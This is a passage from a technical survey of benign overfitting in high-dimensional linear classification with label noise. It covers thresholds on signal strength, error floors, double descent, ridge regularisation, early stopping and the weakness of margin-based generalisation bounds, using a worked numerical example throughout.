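| Chatterji and Long | flipped | n² log n | ‖μ‖² from log n to p/n | exp(−‖μ‖⁴/p) |
| Wang and Thrampoulidis | clean | n log n and n‖μ‖√(log n) | ‖μ‖ above a constant | exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(p + n‖μ‖²)) |
| Wang and Thrampoulidis | flipped | n log n and n‖μ‖√(log n) | ‖μ‖² from a constant to p/n | exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/p) |
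| Cao and colleagues | clean | n² and n‖μ‖√(log n) | ‖μ‖ above a constant | exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(p + n‖μ‖²)) |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | flipped | n²/η² | ‖μ‖ above a constant that depends on η | exp(−(1 − 2η)²/(n/p + p/(n‖μ‖⁴))) |

Chatterji and Long let an adversary choose which examples to mislabel, as long as the corrupted share stays below a small constant. Their proof follows gradient descent on the exponential loss and shows that the losses of any two training points stay within a constant factor of each other. A mislabelled point therefore never dominates the updates, which is the usual risk when an algorithm minimises a convex loss on noisy data. If n is fixed and ‖μ‖ grows like p^β, their bound on the error tends to η for every β in (1/4, 1/2].

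The lower end of that range is close to the best that any method can do. Chatterji and Long cite a result by Jin for the case in which μ has s equal non-zero entries and all the labels are clean. With n constant, no classifier, interpolating or not, can learn if s grows no faster than √p, which corresponds to ‖μ‖ growing no faster than p^(1/4).

Chatterji and Long also ran a simulation with 100 training points, η = 0.05 and up to 3,000 features with values of ±1. A hundred of the features agreed with the true label 70% of the time, which corresponds to ‖μ‖² = 16, and the rest were coin flips. The training error was zero in all 500 runs at each dimension. As p increased, the test error fell at first and then rose. The formula for r accounts for both changes. Extra dimensions make it easier to memorise flipped labels, which shrinks the term proportional to n/p, but they also add noise that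 hides the signal, which enlarges p/(n‖μ‖⁴). The two effects balance at roughly p = 700, but this figure is imprecise because near-orthogonality is poor when p is only seven times n.

The bound by Chatterji and Long does not improve with more training data, because its exponent does not include n. At ‖μ‖² = 36 in the running example, ‖μ‖⁴/p is only 0.13, so with the unspecified constant set to 1 the bound would be 0.98, which is worse than guessing. Wang and Thrampoulidis include the factor n in the exponent, which raises it from 0.13 to 13. For flipped labels, however, their theorem also covers ‖μ‖² only up to order p/n, where κ reaches 1.

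With clean labels, Wang and Thrampoulidis could go past κ = 1, and they found that the error scales differently on each side. Below κ = 1, the exponent in the error grows like n‖μ‖⁴/p, so more data and fewer dimensions both help. Above it, the exponent grows like ‖μ‖², as it does for the best classifier. Cao and colleagues proved the same rate for clean labels and a wider class of noise distributions. For Gaussian noise, they also proved lower bounds that match the rate up to constants in the exponent when either the term for small κ or the term for large κ clearly dominates.

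Hashimoto and colleagues note that, before their work, the noisy case was open for all signals with κ well above 1. Stronger signals are not simply an easier case when some labels are wrong.

### The (p/n)^(1/4) threshold

The theorem by Hashimoto and colleagues bounds the test error by η plus a constant times r². For a fixed flip rate, r² has the order of the sum of three terms, ηn/p, 1/‖μ‖² and p/(n‖μ‖⁴). This bound needs only mild assumptions on the noise, and for Gaussian noise it is exponential, as in the table. The middle term, 1/‖μ‖², is the geometric mean of n/p and p/(n‖μ‖⁴), so all three terms are of the same order when κ is about 1. The largest term is p/(n‖μ‖⁴) when κ is small, which reflects the difficulty of finding a weak signal in many dimensions, and ηn/p when κ is large, which reflects the error from fitting wrong labels. The middle term matters only in a window around κ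 = 1, which runs from about 0.7 to 3.8 at η = 0.1 in the leading-order formula and widens as η shrinks.

An upper bound alone cannot show that overfitting is harmful, since the true error might be much lower. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound for Gaussian noise whose variances in different directions are within constant factors of one another. It shows that r² has the order given above, so the test error cannot be much lower than the upper bound. When the overall scale of the noise is bounded, the result requires p to be much larger than n².

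Under that condition, ηn/p vanishes as n grows, and overfitting is benign if and only if p/(n‖μ‖⁴) tends to zero, that is, if ‖μ‖ is far above (p/n)^(1/4). Above this threshold, the shared part of the output on a new input, about (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖²/p, outweighs the memorising part, which is typically about √(n/p) in size.

In the running example √(p/n) is 10, so ‖μ‖² = 10 lies exactly at the threshold, with ‖μ‖² = 1 a factor of ten below it and ‖μ‖² = 36 a factor of 3.6 above. Suppose now that n grows, p grows faster than n², and ‖μ‖² remains a fixed multiple c of √(p/n). The formula for r then gives a limiting test error of

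η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−(1 − 2η)c).

For c = 0.1, 1 and 3.6, the limiting errors are 0.474, 0.27 and 0.102. All three sequences are tempered, even though the last limit is within 0.2 percentage points of the limiting Bayes error of 0.100. Overfitting is benign only if c grows without limit and harmful only if c shrinks to zero. A low error at one n and p therefore cannot distinguish benign overfitting from mild tempered overfitting.

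The threshold also restricts the benign overfitting theorems to clusters that barely overlap, so label flips account for practically all of the Bayes error. With p far above n², p/n grows without limit, and ‖μ‖ must grow faster than (p/n)^(1/4). If p = n³, for instance, the threshold is ‖μ‖ = √n, which puts the two centres 20 standard deviations apart at n = 100. If ‖μ‖ stays fixed instead, κ tends to zero and overfitting is harmful. When p grows only in proportion to n and ‖μ‖ is fixed, the test error stays above the Bayes error even in the limit.

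Even well-separated clusters can be hard to distinguish by comparing individual points. At ‖μ‖² = 10, two points from the same cluster have a squared distance of about 20,000 with a standard deviation of about 280, and two points from different clusters are on average only 40 further apart. The classifier can use this difference only by pooling many points, which is why more data lowers the threshold. The effect is modest, and a sixteenfold increase in n only halves the signal required.

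### Why a stronger signal stops helping

With clean labels, increasing the signal always helps. With flipped labels the improvement levels off once κ is well above 1. Two of the three terms in the leading-order formula for r² vanish as ‖μ‖ grows, but the third does not depend on ‖μ‖, so r² can never fall below

4η(1 − η)n / ((1 − 2η)²p).

In the running example, the shared part s of the output approaches 1 − 2η = 0.8. A correctly labelled point's own noise supplies the remaining 0.2. A flipped point gets −0.8 from the shared part, so its noise must supply 1.8. These amounts no longer depend on ‖μ‖. The squared length of the memorising part is proportional to the sum of their squares. The 90 correctly labelled points contribute 90 × 0.2² = 3.6 to this sum, and the 10 flipped points contribute 10 × 1.8² = 32.4, which is 90% of the total.

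A floor would remain even without the preference for short weight vectors. Choosing s to minimise r instead of ‖w‖ gives s = 1/(1 − 2η), which lowers the floor only to 4η(1 − η)n/p. In this idealised calculation, the wrong labels prevent any interpolator from going below that value.

The next table extends the running example to stronger signals. The quantity 1/r is the distance from a cluster's centre to the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations of the noise.

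| Signal ‖μ‖² | κ | Distance, clean labels | Distance, η = 0.1 | Angle between w and μ, clean labels | Angle between w and μ, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 72° | 76° |
| 100 | 1 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 45° | 61° |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 11 | 18° | 69° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 6° | 82° |

With clean labels, the classifier w lines up with μ as the signal grows, but with flipped labels the angle between them shrinks to 60 degrees at κ of about 1.7 and then widens again. Accuracy does not fall as w turns away, because the centres also move away from the origin, and their distance to the boundary keeps increasing towards its limit of 13.3. The minimum angle depends only on the flip rate η, since the largest possible cosine is (1 − 2η)/(1 + 2√(η(1 − η))).

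Hashimoto and colleagues explain the turn geometrically. If every input is multiplied by its recorded label, the correctly labelled points surround μ and the flipped ones surround −μ. The plane ⟨w,x⟩ = 1 has to pass through all of these points. As the two groups move apart, any plane that passes through both groups must be nearly parallel to μ, so w is nearly perpendicular to μ.

For most settings with p far above n, the floor has no visible effect on accuracy. At a distance of 13.3 standard deviations, the error probability is far too small for a test to measure. The floor matters when labels are very noisy. At η = 0.4, with n and p unchanged, the greatest possible distance is about 2.0 standard deviations, so the classifier would assign about 2% of new inputs to the wrong cluster even if the clusters were infinitely far apart. The floor is proportional to n/p, so it still tends to zero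 as p/n grows without bound. Flipped labels therefore do not change the threshold for benign overfitting, but they limit how fast the error can approach η.

### Unequal noise directions

Real data usually vary more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, two summaries of these eigenvalues largely replace the dimension p. The first is their sum, tr(Σ), which is about the squared length of a noise vector and determines how easily a classifier can use a training point's own noise to fit its label. The second is the square root of the sum of their squares, ‖Σ‖_F, which is the typical size of the inner product between the noise in a training point and the noise in a new one. Memorising is easy and harmless when tr(Σ) is large compared with ‖Σ‖_F.

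For clean labels and small κ, the bound by Cao and colleagues requires ‖μ‖² to be well above ‖Σ‖_F/√n, which reduces to √(p/n) for equal noise. They illustrate it with eigenvalues λₖ = k^(−α) and a constant number of training points. For α below 1/2, ‖μ‖ has to grow faster than p^(1/4 − α/2), a weaker requirement than the p^(1/4) for equal noise. For α between 1/2 and 1, arbitrarily slow growth in ‖μ‖ is enough, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues stays bounded as p increases.

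The weaker signal requirement applies only in much higher dimensions. The same theorem needs tr(Σ) to exceed a constant times n^(3/2)λ₁, which keeps the noise vectors nearly perpendicular. With α = 0.75 the trace grows only like 4p^(1/4), so even if that constant were 1, a training set of 100 points would need about four billion dimensions. Noise that decays quickly across directions can thus make memorisation harmless in principle, but the theorem then requires impractically high dimensions. At lower dimensions, with p of order n log n and polynomially or exponentially decaying eigenvalues, Buna and colleagues prove that every linear interpolator has an excess error of at least order 1/log n. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of training points.

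How the signal lies relative to the noise matters as much as the eigenvalues. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, study a related model with a single Gaussian cloud and labels generated from a hidden score. They show that benign overfitting can occur with each of two sets of measurements separately but not when they are combined, or only when they are combined.

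### Heavier tails

In the theorems by Hashimoto and colleagues, the noise has the form gWξ, where W is a fixed matrix, ξ has independent entries with slightly more than two finite moments, and g is a random scale that differs from point to point. This noise can vary in length and have heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

For Gaussian ξ and equal variances, the random scale replaces p in the formula for r with p divided by the average of 1/g², as in the earlier example with noise vectors of length 100 and 200. It also changes the error on new inputs, because an input with scale g crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−1/(rg)). In that example, where half of all inputs have twice the usual noise, the formula gives a test error of about 0.174 at ‖μ‖² = 36, compared with 0.108 when every input has the usual noise. About 2% of the ordinary inputs and 16% of the noisier ones fall on the wrong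 side of the boundary. Overfitting is still benign as r tends to zero, but the test error can approach η much more slowly than exponentially, because rare, very noisy inputs account for most of the remaining errors.

The proofs also require a higher dimension p when the tails are heavier. With Gaussian entries and a bounded scale, p of order n² is enough. If the entries are only known to have four finite moments, the sufficient condition in Hashimoto and colleagues rises to order n³, and the exponent grows without bound as the number of finite moments approaches two. Their simulations suggest that benign overfitting fails for features with fewer than two finite moments, but there is no proof yet, and the case of exactly two is open.

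### Adding a bias term

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* extends the results of Hashimoto and colleagues by appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, which turns the bias term into one more weight. The signal has no component in this coordinate, but all the noise vectors have the same one, so every pair of them becomes slightly less perpendicular.

In the running example, the extra coordinate adds 1 to inner products that are typically around 100 in size. These additions all have the same sign, so across the training set they change the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix by up to n = 100, while the eigenvalues are around 10,000. When the noise is equal in all directions, the resulting condition on p is weaker than those already required, so the bias term leaves the threshold unchanged.

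With unequal noise, the shared coordinate can matter more, because tr(Σ) may be much smaller than p. The theorem then requires tr(Σ) to be at least of order n^(3/2) times a power of n that depends on how variable the noise scale is. Flipped labels raise this requirement by a factor of 1/η, which is ten in the running example. No extra condition applies when the labels are clean and the signal exceeds the length of the noise vectors by a large enough factor. These conditions are sufficient, and the added factors may come from how the proof bounds the shared component, so it remains open whether a bias term ever makes benign overfitting harder.

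## What interpolation costs compared with regularisation and early stopping

An interpolating classifier overfits benignly if its excess error tends to zero, however slowly. Another method may still do better with the same training set. The usual alternatives are ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty on ‖w‖² to the loss, and early stopping, which halts gradient descent before it has fitted every label. Comparing them with interpolation requires more precise results than bounds with unspecified constants.

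### Exact errors when n and p grow in proportion

One way to remove the constants is to let n and p grow together while p/n and the signal stay fixed. The clusters then always overlap, and the test error of a trained classifier tends to a computable number. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) does this for inputs from a single Gaussian cloud, with label probabilities that depend on a linear function of the input. Its limits match simulations with n and p of only a few hundred. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2019) covers the two-cluster model with clean labels.

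Both papers rely on an inequality by Gordon that replaces an optimisation over p weights with one over a few numbers. In the two-cluster model the result is easy to interpret. Take a weight vector w of length 1 whose cosine with μ is ρ, and suppose it must give every training point a margin of at least m. If w ignored the noise in the training set, the margins would scatter around ρ‖μ‖ with variance 1, and some would fall short of m. The part of w perpendicular to μ can make up a total squared shortfall of about (1 − ρ²)p. A margin of m is therefore achievable exactly when some ρ satisfies

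n · E[max(0, m − ρ‖μ‖ − G)²] ≤ (1 − ρ²)p,

where G is a standard normal draw. The maximum-margin classifier has the largest such m, and its error is Φ(−ρ‖μ‖) at the matching ρ.

Setting m = 0 gives the number of dimensions at which the training set becomes linearly separable. If μ = 0, the labels are random and the threshold is p = n/2, a classical result by Cover. A signal makes separation easier, and at ‖μ‖² = 1 the threshold for clean labels falls to about 0.27n. If a share η of the labels is flipped, −ρ‖μ‖ replaces ρ‖μ‖ for those points. With η = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.38n at ‖μ‖² = 1 and stays above 0.25n however far apart the clusters are. A training set of 100 points with ten wrong labels therefore becomes separable between about 26 and 38 dimensions when ‖μ‖² is at least 1, far below the 10,000 dimensions of the running example.

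### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model first fits the training set, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, derived exact limits for two overlapping clusters with clean labels. For the square loss without a penalty and clusters of equal size, their equations simplify to

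r² = [1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴)] × F,

where F = 1/(1 − n/p) if p exceeds n and F = 1/(1 − p/n) if p is below n. The bracket is the value of r² for the averaging classifier, which adds up the training inputs multiplied by their labels. F is thus the entire cost of fitting by least squares instead of averaging. It is infinite at p = n, where the error reaches 0.5, and close to 1 when p is far from n in either direction. The leading-order formula for flipped labels needs the same correction when p exceeds n, but in the running example it changes r² by only 1%.

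The table gives the resulting errors at ‖μ‖² = 1 with clean labels, where the Bayes error is 0.159.

| p/n | Averaging classifier | Least squares (minimum-norm interpolator when p > n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.342 |
| 10 | 0.382 | 0.387 |

The second descent is short here. The error falls to about 0.339 near p = 2.4n, then rises towards one half because each extra dimension adds noise and no signal. Deng and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which extra features also carry information. Their learner uses only the first p of d features, so increasing p adds both parameters and signal. When the signal is spread evenly over the features, the lowest error in the two-cluster model occurs in the interpolating range at all three signal strengths they plotted. When later features carry less and less signal, the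 best model can be too small to fit the training set. Their simulations with 200 training points and 600 features agree with the limits.

Mignacco and colleagues find the peak at p = n for the square loss and at the separability threshold for the logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ỹ⟨w,x⟩). A larger training set can therefore increase the error of a model of fixed size by moving the peak towards it. Deng and colleagues give an example with logistic labels in which a model using 40% of the features had a lower error with n = d/3 than with n = d.

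Montanari and colleagues study a linear model designed to mimic a two-layer network with random first-layer weights, and find that the error of the maximum-margin classifier falls steadily as the network widens. This supports the view, often based on double descent, that very large models need no regularisation. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) extends the exact formulas to any number of clusters with arbitrary covariances, and reports that they also capture the learning curves of some two-class tasks on real data. Neither result rules out that a regularised model would do better.

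### Strong ridge regularisation

In the two-cluster model with equal noise in all directions, regularisation removes the peak. Mignacco and colleagues add a penalty (c/2)‖w‖² to the square, logistic and hinge losses and compute the test error for every c. They compare it with what they call the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any method can reach from n examples without knowing μ. This is higher than the Bayes error as defined here, which assumes that μ is known. At p = n and ‖μ‖² = 1, the Bayes-optimal error is 0.240 and the Bayes error is 0.159.

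For clusters of equal size, the error falls as the penalty grows, and in the limit of an infinite penalty it reaches the benchmark for all three losses and every ratio p/n. The reason is that a huge penalty keeps w close to zero, where any smooth loss ℓ is nearly a straight line, ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)ỹ⟨w,x⟩. Minimising the sum of these lines plus the penalty gives

w = −(ℓ′(0)/c) Σ ỹᵢxᵢ,

which points in the direction of the averaging classifier. With clean labels, each ỹᵢxᵢ is a separate noisy measurement of μ, all equally reliable, so their average contains everything the training set reveals about μ. If no direction is more likely than another beforehand, no method can improve on it.

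The averaging column in the table above is therefore the benchmark, and the gap between the columns is the extra error from fitting by least squares. The gap is six percentage points at p = 2n and about half a point at p = 10n. As p/n grows, the interpolator approaches the best error achievable from the data, although that error is high when the signal is weak.

The result depends on the clusters being equally large, because the classifiers of Mignacco and colleagues include a bias term that the penalty does not affect. If one cluster is larger, an infinite penalty shrinks w to zero but leaves the bias, so the classifier assigns every input to the larger cluster. The best penalty is then finite, and the resulting error stays above the benchmark, though the averaging classifier with a well-chosen bias still attains the benchmark. Even when the clusters are equally likely, a finite training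 set usually contains a few more points from one of them, so in practice one has to tune the penalty, for example by cross-validation.

Strong penalties are not always best either. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) studies labels given by the sign of a linear function of the input. In that setting, ridge regression does poorly, while logistic regression comes extremely close to the benchmark with a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

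Flipped labels add a further cost. For the averaging classifier, flips only weaken the pooled signal, and

r² = 1/‖μ‖² + p/((1 − 2η)²n‖μ‖⁴).

Subtracting this from the leading-order value for the interpolator leaves

4η(1 − η)/(1 − 2η)² × (2/‖μ‖² + n/p),

which is zero when η = 0. It comes from the extra weight the interpolator gives to flipped points. The table shows the effect in the running example.

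| Signal ‖μ‖² | Averaging classifier | Minimum-norm interpolator | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.101 |
| 36 | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.100 |

With 100 dimensions per training point, the interpolator loses at most about half a percentage point. Most of its excess error at ‖μ‖² = 1 and 10 reflects how little 100 points reveal about μ, and the averaging classifier has the same problem. The averaging classifier also fits all 100 labels here, so an infinite ridge penalty does not prevent memorisation when p is this large. (With flipped labels, averaging is no longer exactly optimal. When the signal is strong, a learner could in principle spot the points that are probably mislabelled and give them less weight.)

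### When the interpolator beats ridge

Averaging works well because the noise has the same variance in every direction. Wang and Thrampoulidis find the same ranking for noise without a dominant direction, where their error bound improves steadily as the penalty grows. They then consider noise with much higher variance in one direction than in any other, and a signal that lies entirely in one of the low-variance directions.

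The averaging classifier picks up a large random component along the loud direction, and this component disturbs its output on every new input. An interpolator suppresses it. In the bound by Wang and Thrampoulidis, the factor that multiplies the loud component is roughly

(c + T)/(c + T + nλ₁),

where λ₁ is the variance in the loud direction, T is the total variance in all the others, and c is the ridge penalty. In one of their simulations n is 30 and λ₁ is ten times T, so the factor is 1/301 without a penalty and tends to 1 as the penalty grows. With 75 or 100 dimensions a moderate penalty still gave the lowest error, but with several hundred the best penalty was zero. The minimum-norm interpolator also did better than the maximum-margin classifier there when p was large. The theory behind this comparison consists of upper bounds, but the simulations show the reversal directly.

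### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent on the logistic loss links the same two kinds of classifier. Starting from zero, its first step is a multiple of Σ ỹᵢxᵢ, the averaging direction, and its direction eventually converges to that of the maximum margin classifier. Early stopping picks a point on the path between them. Buna and colleagues study how well the best such point performs when the noise has unequal variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and a share η of the labels are flipped.

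With noise covariance Σ, the best classifier is w* = Σ⁻¹μ. Its length matters for the logistic loss even though it does not affect predictions. Averaged over the whole distribution, the logistic loss has its minimum at a multiple of w*, with a factor of 2 for clean labels and a smaller positive factor when labels are flipped. On separable training data the weights keep growing past this point. Buna and colleagues stop at the first step where

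‖w‖ ≥ 4‖w*‖.

This choice guarantees that the weights are not much longer than 4‖w*‖, because the step size limits each update to a length of at most 1. It also guarantees that the training loss is no higher than at the population minimiser, which I call v in this argument.

Suppose the training loss at the stopping time were higher than at v. A standard inequality for gradient descent from zero would then give ‖w − v‖ < ‖v‖. Since ‖v‖ is at most 2‖w*‖, it would follow that ‖w‖ < 4‖w*‖, which contradicts the stopping rule.

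The rule depends on the length of Σ⁻¹μ, but a learner who has only the training set knows neither μ nor Σ. Buna and colleagues therefore present their result as a proof that a good stopping time exists, not as a usable algorithm. In practice, one would monitor the error on held-out data. Theorists have justified data-based stopping rules mainly for regression, where training and testing use the same loss, whereas here the training loss is logistic and the target is the share of wrong predictions.

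The error bound for the stopped classifier reflects a trade-off. Pick a cut-off variance v₀. Learning the signal in each direction with variance above v₀ costs about 1/n, and neglecting the remaining directions costs about v₀. The excess error is then of order

(number of λᵢ above v₀)/n + v₀,

up to small logarithmic terms. If the variances decay polynomially, λᵢ ≈ i^(−2a) with a > 1/2, about v₀^(−1/(2a)) of them exceed v₀, and the two costs balance at n^(−2a/(2a+1)). If they decay exponentially, the number is proportional to log(1/v₀), and the balance is at (log n)/n.

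Buna and colleagues also prove that these rates are minimax-optimal. For any learning method, linear or not, there is a μ for which its excess error is at least of this order. The upper bound depends on a new way of converting excess logistic loss into excess classification error. Near the best linear classifier, both grow with the square of the deviation from it, so the excess logistic loss bounds the excess classification error up to a constant. Standard conversions take a square root, which would turn a rate of n^(−2/3) into n^(−1/3). They also compare the classifier with the best score function of any shape, which is not linear when labels are flipped, so the resulting bound would not tend to zero.

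Their experiment used n = 972, p = 3,888 and η = 0.1, with variances decaying like either i^(−2) or exp(−0.12i). In both cases, the excess error fell at first and then rose as gradient descent approached interpolation. In further runs, the excess error at the stopping time shrank at close to the predicted rates as n grew.

In both spectra almost all the noise lies in a few directions, so memorisation harms generalisation. The ratio of tr(Σ) to ‖Σ‖_F is only about 1.6 for the polynomial spectrum and 4 for the exponential one, compared with 100 in the running example.

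### What every interpolator must lose

The lower bound from Buna and colleagues mentioned earlier covers every linear interpolator, so the rise in error at the end of training is not a fault of the maximum-margin classifier alone. If the signal-to-noise ratio √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) stays constant and p is well above n, the excess error is at least of order n/p, which is about 1/log n when p is about n log n.

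The n/p term comes from a short calculation. Rescale the inputs so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. Unequal noise doesn't affect this bound, because each linear classifier on the original inputs corresponds to one on the rescaled inputs that makes the same predictions. Let θ be the angle between w and the rescaled μ. Because the signal is constant, a constant share of the training points lie clearly on the wrong side of the best boundary, through cluster overlap or flipped labels. To fit them, the part of w perpendicular to the rescaled μ must produce outputs whose squares sum to at least a constant times n cos²θ. With n training points, that sum can be at most about (√n + √p)² sin²θ. Therefore tan²θ is at least of order n/(√n + √p)², and for small angles the excess error is proportional to θ².

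The inequality for the separability threshold implies that, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and η = 0.1, the best-aligned interpolator has an excess error of about 0.025n/p when p is large. Finding that interpolator would require knowing μ, and the one that gradient descent reaches can be far worse. In the running example with ‖μ‖² = 1, the best-aligned interpolator would have an excess error of about 0.00025, compared with 0.25 for the minimum-norm interpolator.

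### Benign in the limit and slow to get there

An interpolator with excess error of order 1/log n would count as benign, because that error tends to zero, but it would need far more data than early stopping to reach a given accuracy. The table lists the number of training points at which each rate reaches a target excess error, with every constant set to 1 and a = 1 for the polynomial spectrum.

| Target excess error | Early stopping, polynomial: n^(−2/3) | Early stopping, exponential: (log n)/n | Any interpolator, p ≈ n log n: 1/log n |
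|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 36 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 90 | 490 million |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 650 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The constants are illustrative, and the true ones can change these figures a lot. With the constant of 0.025 for the best interpolator, the lower bound is below 0.01 from about a dozen training points, so it rules out almost nothing at the targets in the table. At a target of 0.001, it requires roughly 10¹¹ points, while the polynomial early-stopping rate, with its constant still at 1, requires about 32,000. The constants determine the target at which the gap opens. Below that target, the number of points the interpolator needs grows exponentially in the inverse of the target, while the number early stopping needs grows only polynomially.

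The lower bound also does not imply that the maximum-margin classifier's excess error shrinks as fast as 1/log n. For polynomial and exponential spectra, the error might shrink more slowly or not at all, and if it did not shrink, the overfitting would not be benign.

These results do not contradict the theorems that prove benign overfitting, which concern a different limit, where the clusters move apart as n grows and p is at least of order n². The lower bound assumes a constant signal and is strongest when p is only slightly larger than n. If p grows like n², the bound falls to order 1/n, below both early-stopping rates, so it no longer shows that interpolation does worse than early stopping. Buna and colleagues therefore call early stopping necessary only for mild overparameterisation, such as p of order n log n.

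## Why standard generalisation bounds say nothing useful here

The test errors in the running example come from a formula that contains μ, which a learner does not know. A generalisation bound limits the test error without using μ. In its usual form, it guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the test error exceeds the training error by at most a given amount. The user picks δ, often 0.05. An interpolating classifier has zero training error, so this amount is itself the bound on its test error. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous, and a bound of 0.5 guarantees only that the classifier does no worse than coin-flipping.

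The simplest guarantee uses held-out data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on averages of independent quantities, the error on 100 held-out examples lies within 0.14 of the test error with 95% probability. At ‖μ‖² = 36, this would typically guarantee a test error below about 0.25. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) objects that such a check confirms success without explaining it. On this view, an explanation should use only the information the learner had, which is usually just the training set.

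Hoeffding's inequality does not bound the gap between a trained classifier's training and test error. For a classifier fixed in advance, it shows that only a small share of possible samples are misleading, meaning that the classifier's error on them is far from its test error. But a trained classifier depends on its training sample, which may be one that is misleading for that classifier. Uniform convergence handles this by showing that, except on a small share of samples, training and test error are close for every classifier in a class at once, including whichever one the algorithm picks. The resulting bound on the gap grows with the richness of the class. If richness is measured by the number of parameters p, the bound is of order √(p/n), which is 10 in the running example.

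### The margin bound in the running example

A better measure of richness uses the length of w instead of the number of its coordinates. For the class of weight vectors of length at most B, the Rademacher complexity is the average, over random labels ξᵢ = ±1 on the training inputs, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ ξᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ that any w in the class achieves. The best w points along Σ ξᵢxᵢ, whose typical length is R√n if the inputs have length R, because the cross terms cancel on average. The complexity is therefore at most BR/√n.

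In the standard margin bound, which Nagarajan sets out, the test error is at most

average ramp loss on the training set + 2BR/(γ√n) + a confidence term.

The margin γ is a positive number fixed in advance. The ramp loss of a training point is 1 if ỹ⟨w,x⟩ is negative, falls linearly to 0 as ỹ⟨w,x⟩ rises from 0 to γ, and stays at 0 above γ. An interpolator has ỹ⟨w,x⟩ = 1 at every training point, so setting γ = 1 makes the ramp loss zero and reduces the bound to 2‖w‖R/√n plus a confidence term. The confidence term is about 0.12 at n = 100 and δ = 0.05, and the figures below omit it.

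The following values are a calculation from the two-cluster model, not a published result. At the best s, the leading-order formula for the length of w becomes

‖w‖² = (n/p)(1 − (1 − 2η)²κ/(1 + κ)),

and R² is about p + ‖μ‖².

| Signal ‖μ‖² | Margin bound, clean labels | Margin bound, η = 0.1 | Test error, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 0.281 |
| 36 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 0.108 |
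| 100 | 1.42 | 1.66 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.100 |

As ‖μ‖² rises from 1 to 36, the test error falls by a factor of more than four, but the bound with flipped labels falls by only 8%. For completely random labels the formula gives 2, so the bound is nearly the same for a classifier with an error of 0.108 as for one that has learned nothing. A weight vector of length √(n/p) = 0.1 is enough to fit any labelling of the 100 inputs, and the learned vectors are almost that long, between 0.091 and 0.0997. The vectors no longer than the learned one therefore include a near-perfect fit to almost any set of random labels.

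If the labels are clean, a strong enough signal brings the bound below 1, because w can then be much shorter. With flipped labels, ‖w‖² cannot fall below 4η(1 − η)n/p, however far apart the clusters are. At η = 0.1 this is 0.0036, and since R is at least about 100, the bound cannot fall below 2 × 0.06 × 100/10 = 1.2. Its smallest value is higher, about 1.35 near ‖μ‖² = 1,200, because the inputs also get longer as the signal grows.

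The general floor is 4√(η(1 − η)), which does not depend on n or p. It is below 1 only if fewer than about 6.7% of the labels are wrong, and below 0.5 only if fewer than about 1.6% are.

Choosing a different γ does not help. A smaller γ only enlarges the second term. If γ is above 1, every training point has a ramp loss of 1 − 1/γ, so the total is 1 + (b − 1)/γ, where b is the total at γ = 1. This exceeds 1 whenever b does.

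More data barely improve the bound either. If n rises from 100 to 400 at ‖μ‖² = 10, the test error drops from 0.28 to less than 0.19, but the bound only drops from 1.94 to 1.81. The classifier also memorises the noise in each additional point, so ‖w‖ grows from 0.097 to 0.181, which cancels most of the gain from the √n in the denominator.

### Keeping only the classifiers that training produces

A smaller class would give a smaller bound, and most vectors of length 0.09 could be left out because they are nothing like the ones gradient descent would find in two-cluster data. But Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, in one example, even shrinking the class as far as possible barely reduces the bound.

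Their construction is a variant of the two-cluster model with clean labels. Each input has a few noise-free signal coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and p noise coordinates drawn independently with variance 32/p. The learner starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase y⟨w,x⟩. The resulting weights are 2nu on the signal coordinates and Σ yᵢzᵢ on the noise coordinates, which is the averaging classifier. The squared length of the signal divided by the noise variance is p/(8n). For n = 100 and p = 10,000 that is 12.5, close to the middle case of the running example.

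Multiplied by the true label, the output on any input contains a signal part of exactly 4. On a training point, the squared length of the point's own noise adds about 32. On a new input, the noise part averages zero, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/p). The test error is therefore about Φ(−√(p/n)/8), or 0.106 at p = 100n and 0.006 at p = 400n. The margin bound stays at about 1.89 for every n, because ‖w‖ grows at the same rate as the √n in the denominator.

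To find the tightest bound, Nagarajan and Kolter let the analyst choose any collection 𝒮 of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ. The class H then contains only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from training sets in 𝒮, so it cannot be made smaller without changing 𝒮. The bound for this choice is the largest gap between test error and error on S, over every classifier in H and every S in 𝒮. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest such value over all choices of 𝒮.

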